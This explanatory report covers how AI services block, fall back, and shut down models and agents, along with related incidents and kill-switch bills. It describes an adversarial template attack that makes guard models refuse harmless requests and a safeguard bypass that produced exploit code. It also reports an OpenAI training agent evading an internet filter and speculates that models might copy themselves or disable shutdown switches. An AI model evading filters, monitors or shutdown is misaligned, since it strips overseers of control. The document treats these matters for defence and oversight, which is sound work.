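An attacker can also use false stops to keep other people from using a service. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) lists this as a form of denial of service, alongside attacks that trap an agent in an endless loop. The guard rejects users' requests while the engine still has spare capacity, which attacks that prolong generation would consume.

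*LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2024) describes attackers who alter the prompt template, the fixed text that an application adds to each user's message. Attackers might do this through a security hole in the application or by persuading users to install a manipulated template. The added text is short and looks meaningless, but it makes the guard classify harmless requests as unsafe, so the user sees only that the chatbot rejects everything.

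An attacker who knew the guard's parameters, which are public for an open model, could make Llama Guard 3 block over 97% of harmless requests by adding about 30 characters. Without the parameters, the attack caused 51% to 87% to be blocked, depending on where the added text appeared in the prompt. Llama Guard 3 was more vulnerable than the first Llama Guard, possibly because its developers focused more on missed attacks than on false alarms.

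The attack made GPT-4o refuse in fewer than 16% of cases. These were model refusals rather than classifier blocks, so the figure does not measure how well a separate commercial guard would resist the attack. Zhang and colleagues suspect that stronger reasoning protected GPT-4o, but they did not test this. They also found that an attacker could make GPT-3.5 refuse 78% of harmless requests by putting 20 manipulated examples in the data used to adapt it.

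The researchers tried two existing jailbreak defences. One randomly changes parts of the text before the guard reads it, and the other adds a protective instruction. Both weakened the attack, but it still blocked at least 40% of requests. Both also made the guard so inaccurate that a company would be better off without them. With either defence in place, the guard caught fewer than 30% of harmful requests and flagged more than 10% of harmless ones even without an attack.

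Zhang and colleagues instead recommend ordinary protection against software vulnerabilities and phishing, and a manual check of the whole system when many requests fail. The bank can keep its templates on its own server, where a manipulated app cannot change them, and regularly compare them with an approved copy. It should also count blocks separately for each version of its app. If a manipulated version sends 100 of the day's 10,000 requests and the guard blocks 97 of them, the bank's total rises from about 5 blocks a day to about 100. Staff might overlook that total because it is only about 1% of all requests, but the block rate for the affected version is 97%. Staff can then restore the approved template and leave the guard running.

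## What users and applications receive after a stop

After a stop, the application has to decide what to show the user and what to send to the model next. The right choice depends on what ended the answer. In Anthropic's interface, the application can distinguish four cases:

| What ended the answer | What the application receives | What it can do next |
|---|---|---|
| Model refusal | A successful response in ordinary text | Show it like any other answer |
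| Classifier block | A successful response with the stop reason "refusal" | Discard partial text, then try another model or reset the conversation |
| Input error | An error with the status code 400 | Correct the request |
| Cancellation | No final message, because the application closed the connection | Save or delete the partial text |

Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* lists all of these except cancellation. Model refusals are the hardest to count because they look like any other text. However, an earlier developer guide, *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), describes them as also carrying the stop reason "refusal", so an application should not rely on the stop reason to find them.

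### Blocks that look like successes

A classifier block returns status code 200, which web servers use for success. If Anthropic's classifiers block 300 of the 10,000 requests the bank's chatbot sends in a day, 300 customers get an empty or unfinished reply, but the bank's error rate stays at zero. Batch jobs have the same problem, because Anthropic marks a blocked item as "succeeded".

Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* recommends recording each block and each answer from a fallback model, then raising an alarm when the two counts diverge. If a bank records 300 blocks and 280 fallback answers, 20 blocked requests went unanswered.

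Blocks can also distort test results. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's tool for evaluating models, reports a block as "content_filter". According to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, a blocked test item typically scores zero, as if the model had failed. A model that the classifiers block on 20 of 100 questions could therefore lose up to 20 points without attempting those questions. Inspect has an optional setting that raises an error instead.

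A block usually comes with a category, such as "cyber" or "bio", but this field can be empty, so the application should check the stop reason first and use the category only to decide what to do next. One category, "reasoning_extraction", often results from a developer's mistake. It covers requests for the model to write out its internal reasoning, for example in a "reasoning" field of a JSON reply. If the bank's own instructions contain such a field, the classifier may block every customer. Anthropic recommends no fallback model for this category, so the bank has to change its instructions.

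### Discarding the text and resetting the conversation

When a classifier blocks an answer partway through and no other model continues it, Anthropic advises developers to discard the partial output. The text may lack an important condition or end inside a tool call, like an answer cut off by an output limit. It may also contain the beginning of the content that the classifier flagged.

The application also has to change the conversation history before it continues with the same model. Each new request includes the earlier messages, and the classifier reads them again. Suppose a bank customer pastes a suspicious email containing malicious code and asks whether the bank sent it. If the classifier blocks that message and the application leaves it in the history, the classifier will probably block her next question too, even if it is about opening hours.

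The application can remove or rephrase the message that caused the block, or clear the whole history. Removing one message preserves more of the customer's work, but the application has to find the right one. Anthropic's classifiers also check files, search results and stored memories, so the cause may be something the customer did not type. If an attached document caused the block, rewording the question will not help.

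### Fallback before and during an answer

With fallback, another model answers a blocked request, so the customer doesn't have to reset the conversation. Anthropic uses fallback for Claude Fable 5, which was its most capable generally available model when it was released in June 2026. In Anthropic's chat applications, blocked Fable 5 requests go to a less capable Claude Opus model by default. Developers who use the API have to request fallback.

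A block before any output leads to the following steps:

1. The application sends Fable 5 a request with fallback enabled.
2. A classifier blocks the request before Fable 5 has sent any text.
3. Anthropic's server runs the same request on the second model.
4. The answer arrives under the second model's name. It begins with a marker that records which model declined, which one took over, and the category of the block.

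The customer has to wait for both attempts before she sees the first word, but she receives a complete answer from one model.

If the classifier intervenes after 100 tokens of a 300-token streaming answer, the customer already has a third of the text:

1. The server closes the unfinished piece of text and adds the marker.
2. The server passes the 100 tokens to the second model as context, without Fable 5's thinking or tool calls.
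3. The second model continues the answer on the same stream.
4. The final message lists the tokens that each model used.

The first 100 tokens stay on the customer's screen, so this kind of fallback does not reduce exposure. The stream also opened under Fable 5's name, so a bank that logs only the opening message will credit Fable 5 with an answer that another model mostly wrote. When the customer writes again, the application must send back the text and the marker but omit the thinking and unfinished tool calls before the marker, because they can make the next request fail.

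If the application requested the whole answer at once instead of a stream, the server discards the partial text and the second model starts from the beginning.

Fallback makes most sense when the danger comes from the first model's ability. A less capable model would be less help in a cyberattack, but it could write a threatening letter just as well. Anthropic therefore sets the response by model and category, and it declines some requests outright. For example, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that attempts to extract Opus 5's internal reasoning do not fall back to another model.

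### Choosing the models and staying with one

Developers can let Anthropic choose the fallback model for each category or list up to three models themselves. The server tries the listed models in order, and if all of them decline, the application receives the last model's refusal. Each listed model must support every feature the request uses, or the server normally rejects the request at the start.

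Only a classifier block triggers this fallback. If Fable 5 is overloaded, the application receives an error that it has to handle itself. If the fallback model is overloaded or has reached its rate limit, the server skips the attempt and returns the preceding refusal, with the name of a model to try directly.

The fallback model needs capacity for more requests than the classifiers block, because later messages in a blocked conversation usually go to it too. Anthropic's server records which model answered and sends further requests in the same conversation straight to that model for about an hour, if those requests also have fallback enabled. If the classifiers block 500 conversations a day and each customer sends four more messages within the hour, the fallback model has to handle about 2,500 requests a day.

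This routing avoids a second wait and another predictable block. But after a customer asks one question about malware, the weaker model may also answer her unrelated questions, such as ones about her mortgage. Anthropic does not guarantee the routing, so the application must be ready for requests to go to Fable 5 again at any time. The server identifies the conversation by a hash, a short code calculated from the earlier messages, and does not store the messages themselves for this purpose. These later answers carry no fallback marker because no model declined the requests, so the application has to check the usage record to see which model answered.

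Fallback applies to individual requests. A developer might enable it for the bank's normal messages but forget the "try again" button, which builds its own request. If several agents work together, each agent's calls need the setting. Bricken and colleagues note that only the blocked agent moves to another model, while the others stay on Fable 5.

According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the chat applications show a notice that the model has changed and a label on the answer. The conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back, which may cause another block if the original message is still in the history. If users turn off automatic switching, a block pauses the conversation, and they can edit the message or send it to another model.

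### What a block costs

At its launch, Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. The input for one of the bank's 3,000-token conversations would therefore cost 3 cents. If a classifier blocks the answer after 100 tokens, the bank pays for the input and those 100 tokens, a total of 3.5 cents. The bank also pays for the second model's answer, at that model's price.

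In June 2026, Anthropic did not charge for requests blocked before any output. By September, it was charging for the input when the block's category was biology, the development of advanced language models, or the extraction of reasoning. Blocks for cybersecurity and general harms remained free. Anthropic says it charges for the three categories because they have few false stops and because the charge makes large-scale attempts to get around the safeguards more expensive. An attacker who tries 10,000 versions of a 3,000-token biology prompt would pay $300, which might deter a hobbyist but not a well-funded group. Honest researchers also pay when their requests are blocked by mistake in these categories.

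Switching models can add a less obvious cost because one model cannot use another's KV cache, so the second model has to process the whole conversation again. Bricken and colleagues explain that storing a prompt in the cache costs 1.25 or 2 times the normal input price, depending on how long it stays there, while reading a stored prompt costs a tenth of the normal price. Anthropic gives a credit that reduces the charge to the reading rate, as if the second model had already stored the conversation. The server applies the credit automatically when it handles the fallback, but developers who write their own retry have to claim it and send exactly the same prompt.

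### Fable 5's safety margin

Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block too much, and reported at launch that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Its earlier weapons classifiers had a 0.05% refusal rate, but that rate is per exchange and covers fewer topics. A session can contain many exchanges, so the two figures do not show how much stricter Fable 5 was.

Biology had the broadest restrictions, and almost every question went to the weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that harmful and useful research can look alike. Scientists grow dangerous pathogens to make live vaccines, for instance, and a malicious user can present a weapons project as ordinary medical work. Anthropic therefore added a safety margin, a range of requests that the classifier blocks even though they are very likely harmless. According to the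 company, narrowing the margin first would have made users in every other field wait weeks or months longer for the release.

In August 2026, Anthropic reduced this margin. It rewrote the classifier's list of permitted and forbidden content, described harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. In the company's own tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. This figure counts all fallbacks, so it does not show how many of the remaining ones were mistakes. Anthropic also checked that the classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests, but this does not rule out that it now misses more of them.

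People with everyday health questions gained most from the change. Someone asking about a blood test should now usually get an answer from Fable 5, though a toxicologist may still get one from the weaker model. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was still unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development, and planned to give verified researchers separate access.

In cybersecurity, the margin widened instead. When Anthropic restored Fable 5 after a suspension in June, it added a classifier that flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. A company that measured its fallback rate at launch would have needed to remeasure it after each of these updates.

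### Interventions that users could not see

Fable 5 originally had another safeguard, for requests for help with developing advanced language models, such as designing the systems used to train them. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would make the answers less effective without telling the user, and nothing in the response would show it. Willison (2026) quotes this policy from the system card, Anthropic's safety document for the model.

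According to the passage, Anthropic could change the prompt, add numbers to the model's activations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction, or apply a small set of additional trained weights. Anthropic expected the restriction to affect about 0.03% of traffic, or about 3,000 requests in every 10 million. This traffic would be concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations, so a few of them could have met the restriction often.

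Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that the company added the restriction because it feared Fable 5 would help other developers build equally risky systems without adequate safeguards. Its terms already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but some developers might ignore them. In a later statement, which Willison reproduced, Anthropic said it had hidden the safeguard because users can probe a visible one to find its limits, so making it robust takes time. A hidden safeguard can cover a narrower set of requests, so Anthropic could release the model sooner and with very few false stops.

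Critics objected within hours of the release, and Goldman (2026) collected several of their responses in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the hidden loss of access "appalling" and considered the policy hostile to science. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, said Anthropic could still use its best model for its own research, so AI would keep advancing while the company gained power over its rivals. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, argued that the restriction would slow scientific work, including the use of AI against cancer and Alzheimer's disease.

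*Notes on Inference Integrity*, by the research organisation Forethought, examines the concealment in more detail. Claude's constitution, which describes how Anthropic wants the model to behave, asks Claude to be open about any way in which it is not helping fully. The hidden safeguard arguably made the whole system do the opposite, even though the model's training goals had not changed. Forethought warns that a company could use the same methods to alter answers for one political group or even one person. Outsiders would find this very hard to detect, and governments might press companies to do it. The article proposes that companies promise not to use undisclosed interventions of this kind and apply their published rules to the whole system, not just the model. Employees could then report violations, and outside inspectors could eventually verify compliance.

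Anthropic announced its reversal the day after the release. Flagged requests would now fall back visibly to Opus 4.8, and the API would return a reason for the refusal. The company apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and warned that users might see more false stops while it refined the classifiers. The change addressed the objection to secrecy but left the restriction in place, so Howard's and Neyshabur's arguments still apply. Willison wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction.

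Anthropic's argument about probing has some merit, because an attacker can learn from a visible block which attempts failed. But hiding the safeguard makes false stops much more harmful. A researcher who sees a block can use another model, but one who receives a deliberately weakened answer may build on it or waste days looking for an error in her own work. None of the monitoring described above would help, because the response would carry an ordinary stop reason and Fable 5's name.

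Anthropic also uses a check that users do not see and that does not change or cut off the answer. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude assesses the safety of each conversation after responding. On Fable 5, the check flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The system cannot block a request by itself, according to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*. A mistaken flag may lead Anthropic to keep or review a conversation, which raises a privacy concern.

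### Blocks at OpenAI and on cloud platforms

OpenAI reports some blocks as errors. Its *Cybersecurity checks* describes the error code "cyber_policy" for models with advanced cybersecurity abilities. If OpenAI has agreed not to retain a customer's data, a single suspicious request can produce this error, even partway through a stream. Other customers get the error after suspicious activity has passed a threshold and OpenAI has temporarily revoked their access. A bank that uses both companies would detect these OpenAI blocks through its error monitoring but miss Anthropic's, so it has to count the two separately.

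If the bank does not send OpenAI a separate identifier for each customer, OpenAI may suspend the whole bank's access because of one person's requests. With identifiers, OpenAI may restrict only that person, after human review and warnings. The bank can use coded customer numbers to avoid revealing names.

OpenAI can also delay a suspicious user's stream while it checks the answer. If the answer fails, OpenAI stops the request before the user sees any text. This prevents the user from seeing part of the answer, as can happen when Anthropic blocks one mid-stream, but it makes the user wait even if the answer is harmless.

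In February 2026, OpenAI's systems sent high-risk requests for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, to the less capable GPT-5.2. OpenAI promised in *Cyber Safety* to add a notice of the switch to all its coding applications within days, but at first only a test version of the command-line tool had one. The request logs showed which model had answered. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI instead displays a message that additional checks are running and may let the user switch to a faster, less capable model. If the original answer fails the checks, the user sees "This content can't be shown". After many risky requests, OpenAI may temporarily check every request from the account, including those about harmless topics.

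A company that uses Claude through a cloud platform may get Anthropic's blocks without the automatic fallback. UK AISI's tool gives a warning and ignores its fallback setting when it connects to Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI or Microsoft's Azure. If the bank moves its chatbot from Anthropic's API to Bedrock, it therefore has to add the retry to its application, which it can do with Anthropic's software for any platform. Without the retry, a customer receives only a refusal, even if the second model could have answered the question.

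## Taking one model out of service while others keep running

Fallback moves a single blocked request to another model. Sometimes an operator has to move all of a model's requests, because the model keeps returning errors, has a dangerous flaw or has become illegal to offer. The other models on the service should keep working.

### Router switches, credentials and servers

The mildest control is a switch in the router. The router keeps a list of the models it may use, and when an operator marks one as disabled, the router rejects new requests for it or sends them elsewhere. Large services run many copies of the router, so the switch takes full effect only after every copy has read the updated list. If each copy checks the list every 30 seconds, at staggered times, a model that receives 600 requests a second will receive about 9,000 more before the last copy stops sending them.

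Some programs, such as a developer's test script or a partner's cloud service, may reach the model without going through the router. The operator can block them by revoking their credentials, the keys or permissions a program presents with each request. Each model needs separate permissions, because if the bank uses one key for all its models, revoking it cuts off access to all of them. Services usually check credentials when a request arrives, so revoking them may not stop an answer the model is already generating.

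Shutting down the model's servers also stops requests that are already running, however they arrived. It is the slowest control to reverse because the model must be loaded again. A model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each occupies 140 GB, so a server that reads 2 GB a second needs 70 seconds just to load it. Many services have supervising software that restarts any server that stops, so the operator must first set that software to run zero copies of the model.

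### Draining and killing

An operator can drain a model, which means refusing new requests and letting the running ones finish, or kill it, which means cancelling the running requests as well. A model that receives 600 requests a second and takes six seconds per answer has 3,600 answers in progress at any moment. Killing the model cuts off all of them, while draining it lets nearly all finish within six seconds. A few long requests can delay a drain, because a reasoning model may need more than eight minutes for one answer. Operators can set a deadline, such as 30 seconds, and cancel whatever is still running.

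Draining suits planned maintenance and faults that affect only new requests. If the model is giving out dangerous instructions, the operator should kill it. The 3,600 answers would each be 300 tokens long when complete and are half finished on average, so a drain would send users another 540,000 tokens. Killing a model that is using tools is also risky, because it may interrupt a task between two steps. If the bank's chatbot has cancelled a customer's old card but not yet ordered the new one, staff need a record of the unfinished task.

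### The routing circuit breaker

A routing circuit breaker automatically disables a failing model. It has three states. When the breaker is closed, the router sends requests to the model as usual. When it is open, the router sends it none. When it is half-open, the router sends a few requests to test whether the model has recovered.

```
closed:
    send requests to the model and record which ones fail
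    if at least 50 of the last 100 requests failed:
        become open and start a 60-second timer

open:
    send requests to another model, or refuse them
    when the timer ends:
        become half-open

half-open:
    send 10 test requests to the model
    send all others to another model, or refuse them
    if fewer than 5 of the 10 fail:
        become closed and clear the record
    otherwise:
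        become open and restart the timer
```

These thresholds are the defaults in Resilience4j, a widely used Java library, but they do not suit every service. At 600 requests a second, 100 requests arrive in a sixth of a second, so a brief network fault could open the breaker. The bank's chatbot gives 10,000 answers a day, about one every nine seconds. If its model failed completely, the 50th failure would come after seven minutes. A breaker set to open after five failures in a row would open in about 45 seconds.

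The operator also has to decide what counts as a failure. Timeouts and server errors should count, but user cancellations and errors caused by badly formed requests should not. If badly formed requests counted, one customer's faulty program could disable the model for everyone. Anthropic returns classifier blocks as successful responses, so a circuit breaker that checks only error codes does not count them.

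Partial faults are harder to handle. On 16 June 2026, according to a notice copied by IsDown (2026), a site that collects companies' status reports, about 10% of requests to all of Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus models failed for 37 minutes. Opus 4.8 kept failing at that rate for another 80 minutes. A breaker set to open at a 50% failure rate would have stayed closed throughout. That may be right if no other model has spare capacity, because about 90% of requests still succeeded. A company with a good backup could choose a lower threshold.

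To keep a model switched off on purpose, the operator needs a manual setting that overrides the breaker. Otherwise, the breaker would test the model every minute and, if the model responded, reopen it to all users.

### Where the traffic goes

Disabling a model does not reduce the number of people asking questions. Suppose a provider's model A serves 600 requests a second, while model B serves 300 and has the capacity for 500. If the provider disables A and sends its traffic to B, the number of requests B cannot serve each second is

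600 + 300 − 500 = 400.

If B queues the 400 requests a second that it can't handle, 24,000 are waiting after a minute, and a new request has to wait 48 seconds. Many clients will time out and try again. If each of the 400 is retried once, B receives up to 1,300 requests a second, so a fault in one model can bring down the other.

To prevent this, the router can shed load, which means refusing some requests immediately so that the rest get normal service. Refusing requests at random would turn away 44% of all users, including 133 requests a second from people who were already using B. If the router reserves room for B's users, it can serve all of them and one in three of A's. It can also rank requests by urgency, so that a bank customer reporting a stolen card goes ahead of one comparing mortgages. The router should give refused clients different times to retry, or they will all return at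 once.

The provider can also add capacity. If one copy of B handles 50 requests a second, the provider needs eight more. Once A's servers have shut down, the provider can load B onto their processors if the hardware suits B, but this takes minutes. A company that rents its models can't do this and has to arrange a higher rate limit for its backup model in advance.

Shorter answers also let B serve more requests. With 300-token answers, B's limit of 500 requests a second equals 150,000 tokens a second. Not counting the work of reading prompts, that is enough for all 900 requests a second if the average answer falls to 167 tokens. But B may have less capacity than usual at first, because it has no KV cache for A's conversations. If A can stay online a little longer, the provider can move 200 requests a second immediately and the rest as new copies of B start up.

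### Shared parts

A backup model helps only if it does not fail together with the first one. Two models can depend on the same parts:

| Shared part | How both models can stop | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Guard model | The guard fails, and the application shows no unchecked text | A second guard on separate servers |
| Router | A crash or a wrong setting blocks every request | A second router, or a direct connection for emergencies |
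| Account | The provider suspends the account, or one model uses up a common rate limit | An account with another provider |
| Servers | A hardware fault or shortage of memory affects every model on them | Separate servers for the backup |
| Weights | Two products use the same underlying model and have the same flaw | A backup from another model family |

Suppose each of two models is unavailable 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, both are down 0.01% of the time. If a shared part causes half of each model's downtime, both are down at least 0.5% of the time, or 50 times as often.

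The 16 June fault shows that models from one provider can fail together. A week later, errors affected several Claude models at once, along with Anthropic's chat site, API and coding tool (The Next Web, *Claude’s latest wobble lands in a worse week*, 2026). A bank using one Claude model as a backup for another might have had trouble with both. Anthropic's two newest models were already unavailable for a different reason when the two faults occurred.

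### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model, according to Fortune (2026). The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic employees who were not US citizens.

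To comply with the directive, Anthropic had to disable both models for everyone, including the Americans who were still allowed to use them. The directive took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not order a general shutdown.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the time the directive arrived. The later times on the first night come from notices by Anthropic, Amazon's cloud service AWS and the web-hosting company Netlify. IsDown copied the Anthropic and AWS notices in *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) and *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), and Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026) has the Netlify notice.

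| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 June, 21:21 | Anthropic receives the directive |
| 13 June, 00:50 | Anthropic announces the suspension on its status page |
| 13 June, 01:26 | AWS announces that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions |
| 13 June, 08:25 | Netlify reports that requests to Fable 5 through its gateway are failing |
| 26 June | The government approves access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations |
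| 30 June | The government lifts the export controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns for users worldwide |

Anthropic took about three and a half hours to announce the suspension, though it may have begun blocking requests earlier. It did not say in its announcements whether it let running answers finish or cut them off. New requests through Netlify failed instead of moving to another model. Anthropic's automatic fallback covers only requests blocked by a classifier, so applications needed their own rule for choosing a replacement model.

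All other Claude models stayed available, including Opus 4.8, although its error rate was higher from 02:03, just over an hour after the announcement, according to IsDown. The timing is weak evidence that a rush of former Fable 5 users caused the errors, because Opus 4.8 had also had errors a few days earlier, before Fable 5 was released, and Anthropic gave no cause in its notice.

The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and that less capable models could do the same work. It argued that applying this standard to every company would essentially halt the release of new frontier models. It also complained that the letter gave no details of the security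 concern. The government's reasons are known mainly from Anthropic's account, so it is hard to judge how serious the government thought the danger was.

Anthropic restored the models in stages, starting with Fable 5 on its own platforms. It promised to restore Fable 5 on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft's platform as quickly as possible, and was still negotiating with the government about access to Mythos 5 for further partners. A company that rents Fable 5 through a cloud platform therefore had to check separately whether the model was available there. Netlify marked the incident as resolved on its status page on 15 June, more than two weeks before Fable 5 returned, so the page was not a reliable way to check.

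Anthropic could switch off a model for everyone, but not for only one legal category of users. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls that establish users' nationality. Banks already check customers' identity documents, but a public chat service would have to collect them from millions of people, which creates a privacy risk. Without these checks, a similar order would probably cut off all users again.

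### OpenAI's pause of tool use

In September 2026, OpenAI paused some activities without taking a whole model out of service. During a training run on 20 September, an agent got past a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI ended that run, Press Trust of India reported. It said it would also pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as any inference in which they use tools, and it defined tool use broadly. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

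The announced pause did not cover inference without tools. A model that can only write text cannot open a website or run a program by itself, so removing its tools prevents this kind of incident while leaving the model available for other work. The bank could do the same by having its router reject any request that offers the model tools. The chatbot could still explain to customers how to block a card, but it could no longer do so for them. To stop tool calls in conversations already running, the bank would also have to revoke the tools' credentials.

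### What the law requires

Anthropic and OpenAI could stop their models because they had built the means to do so. In the European Union, Article 14 of the AI Act says providers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can halt them in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure. The bank's support chatbot would probably not count as high-risk, but a system that assesses customers' creditworthiness would. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

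The United States has no equivalent federal law. Supporters of new legislation quoted by Ted Lieu's office argue that nothing guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful models when something goes wrong. Lieu, a Democratic congressman, and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill in July 2026 to change this. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require companies to be able to do four things:

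- stop a model from generating output,
- end users' access to it,
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use,
- shut it down completely.

The Department of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules. It would have to consider whether a stop could disrupt critical infrastructure, as well as milder measures such as slowing the model down, disabling one of its abilities or moving the work that depends on it to a backup system.

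The department could order a stop after a "covered incident". Such incidents include interference with a lawful shutdown instruction and unintended conduct by a model that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. They also include a model hiding its actions from a monitor or pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. The company would have to carry out the order and notify users where practicable. It would also have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, so engineers would need to save the servers' logs before shutting them down.

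A company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but it would have to obey the order in the meantime. If the department did not reply within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Defying an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day, or $380 million over 19 days, roughly the length of the Fable 5 suspension.

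The bill covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, if the company earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. A newly released model has no earnings from the previous year, so unless "technology" covers a company's whole line of models, the duty might not apply to the model in its first months, when its operators know least about it. The department could correct this when it updates the definitions.

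The bill also exempts incidents during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill followed a breach at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by an agent built on OpenAI models. That breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered the incident that prompted it. It would probably not have covered the Fable 5 bypass either, because a user getting around a safeguard does not by itself meet the definition of an incident. The government could still have used export controls.

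The AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in every advanced model sold in the United States and leave its use to the developer. On 16 September 2026, the bill's Senate sponsor, Republican John Kennedy, asked the Senate to fast-track it, but fellow Republican Rand Paul objected (News, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). Paul feared that an open-ended rule would cover search engines and medical software, and proposed a committee to study the risks first. Kennedy rejected this as a further delay. A week later, Tom Kean Jr introduced a bill of the same name in the House.

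The Stop Rogue AI Act, which Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in September, directs the US National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish standards and best practices for organisations that deploy AI agents, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), from Gottheimer's office, says the bill aims to help businesses and federal agencies find and stop dangerous agents in their own networks. Many organisations seem to need this help. In a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks, 79% had no tested way to shut down a running agent in real time, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*.

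None of the three bills had become law by early December 2026. The AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, though Lieu hoped to pass it before the session ended. Any bill not enacted by then must be reintroduced in the new Congress in January. Democrats will control both chambers, but in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects the split between Congress and the White House to make the scope and timing of any law uncertain. For now, the main federal arrangement is an accord that six technology executives signed with President Trump in September. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes it as voluntary and focused on measures such as internal and external safety audits.

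### Copies that no switch can reach

Critics doubt that a legal duty to build a switch would give anyone real control. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro that AI already runs on phones, laptops and data centre networks, and that someone would have to find all of it before shutting it down. Semafor suggests that a model might resist by copying itself across the internet, hiding its motives or disabling the switch.

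Wilson's objection is correct for models whose weights are public, because anyone who has downloaded the file can run it on their own hardware, where the developer controls no router, credentials or servers. The objection is much weaker for models that run only on their developer's servers and a few cloud platforms. Anthropic needed AWS's cooperation to withdraw Fable 5, but it did not have to find copies on customers' laptops. The AI Kill Switch Act mainly covers this second group, because it applies to companies that offer a model through a hosted service or similar connection.

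Operators can stop a model that resists shutdown by using a switch in the router or cutting power to its server, as long as the model cannot change those controls. They should therefore keep the controls and the passwords for them out of reach of any account that an agent uses. If a model copied its weights to an outside computer, shutting down the original would not remove the copy, so operators also have to watch for large data transfers from the servers that hold the weights.

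Darren Guccione, who heads the security company Keeper Security, accepts that a kill switch would not make AI secure by itself, but defends it as a minimum emergency measure for the most advanced models. Gary Barlet of Illumio, another security company, warns that a switch used too readily or without clear standards could do economic harm, because many businesses would suddenly lose a model they rely on. To prepare, Guccione recommends that companies list every process that depends on a model and make a fallback plan for the most important ones, and Barlet recommends having models from more than one provider.

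## Stopping one agent in a group of cooperating agents

An agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop. As OpenAI's *Running agents* explains, the software calls the model and, if the output contains tool calls, runs them and calls the model again with the results. This repeats until the run reaches a stopping point, such as a final answer.

For larger jobs, a coordinator divides the work among several agents. The coordinator can be another agent or an ordinary program. Suppose a customer asks the bank to close her savings account and move the $500 in it to another bank. The coordinator starts one agent to look for standing orders, one to transfer the money and one to write the confirmation letter. If the transfer agent starts using the wrong account number, the bank's staff need to stop it without stopping the other two.

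### Work that continues after the text ends

The inference engine can abort the transfer agent's current request like any other. But most of an agent's work happens outside the engine, and three kinds can continue after the text stops:

- a tool call that another program has already accepted, such as a payment,
- a background job, such as a search through old statements,
- another agent that the first one started, which has its own loop.

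Often the agent is waiting for a tool, so there is no text generation to stop. Unless staff also end the agent's loop, the software will call the model again as soon as the tool returns its result.

Agents, like requests, can be orphaned. An orphaned request ends no later than its output limit, but an orphaned agent can make new requests, spend money and change records. If it has 50 steps left and each takes ten seconds, it will run for more than eight minutes.

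### Cancelling the whole tree

The agents and jobs form a tree, in which each branch contains everything that one agent started:

```
coordinator
├── standing-order agent
├── transfer agent              (stop this branch)
│   ├── payment tool call
│   └── fraud-check agent
│       └── search of old statements
└── letter agent
```

To stop the transfer agent, the supervising software has to stop its whole branch:

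1. The software marks the branch as stopping and refuses to start any new tool call or agent in it. Otherwise, the transfer agent could start another job while the signal is on its way.
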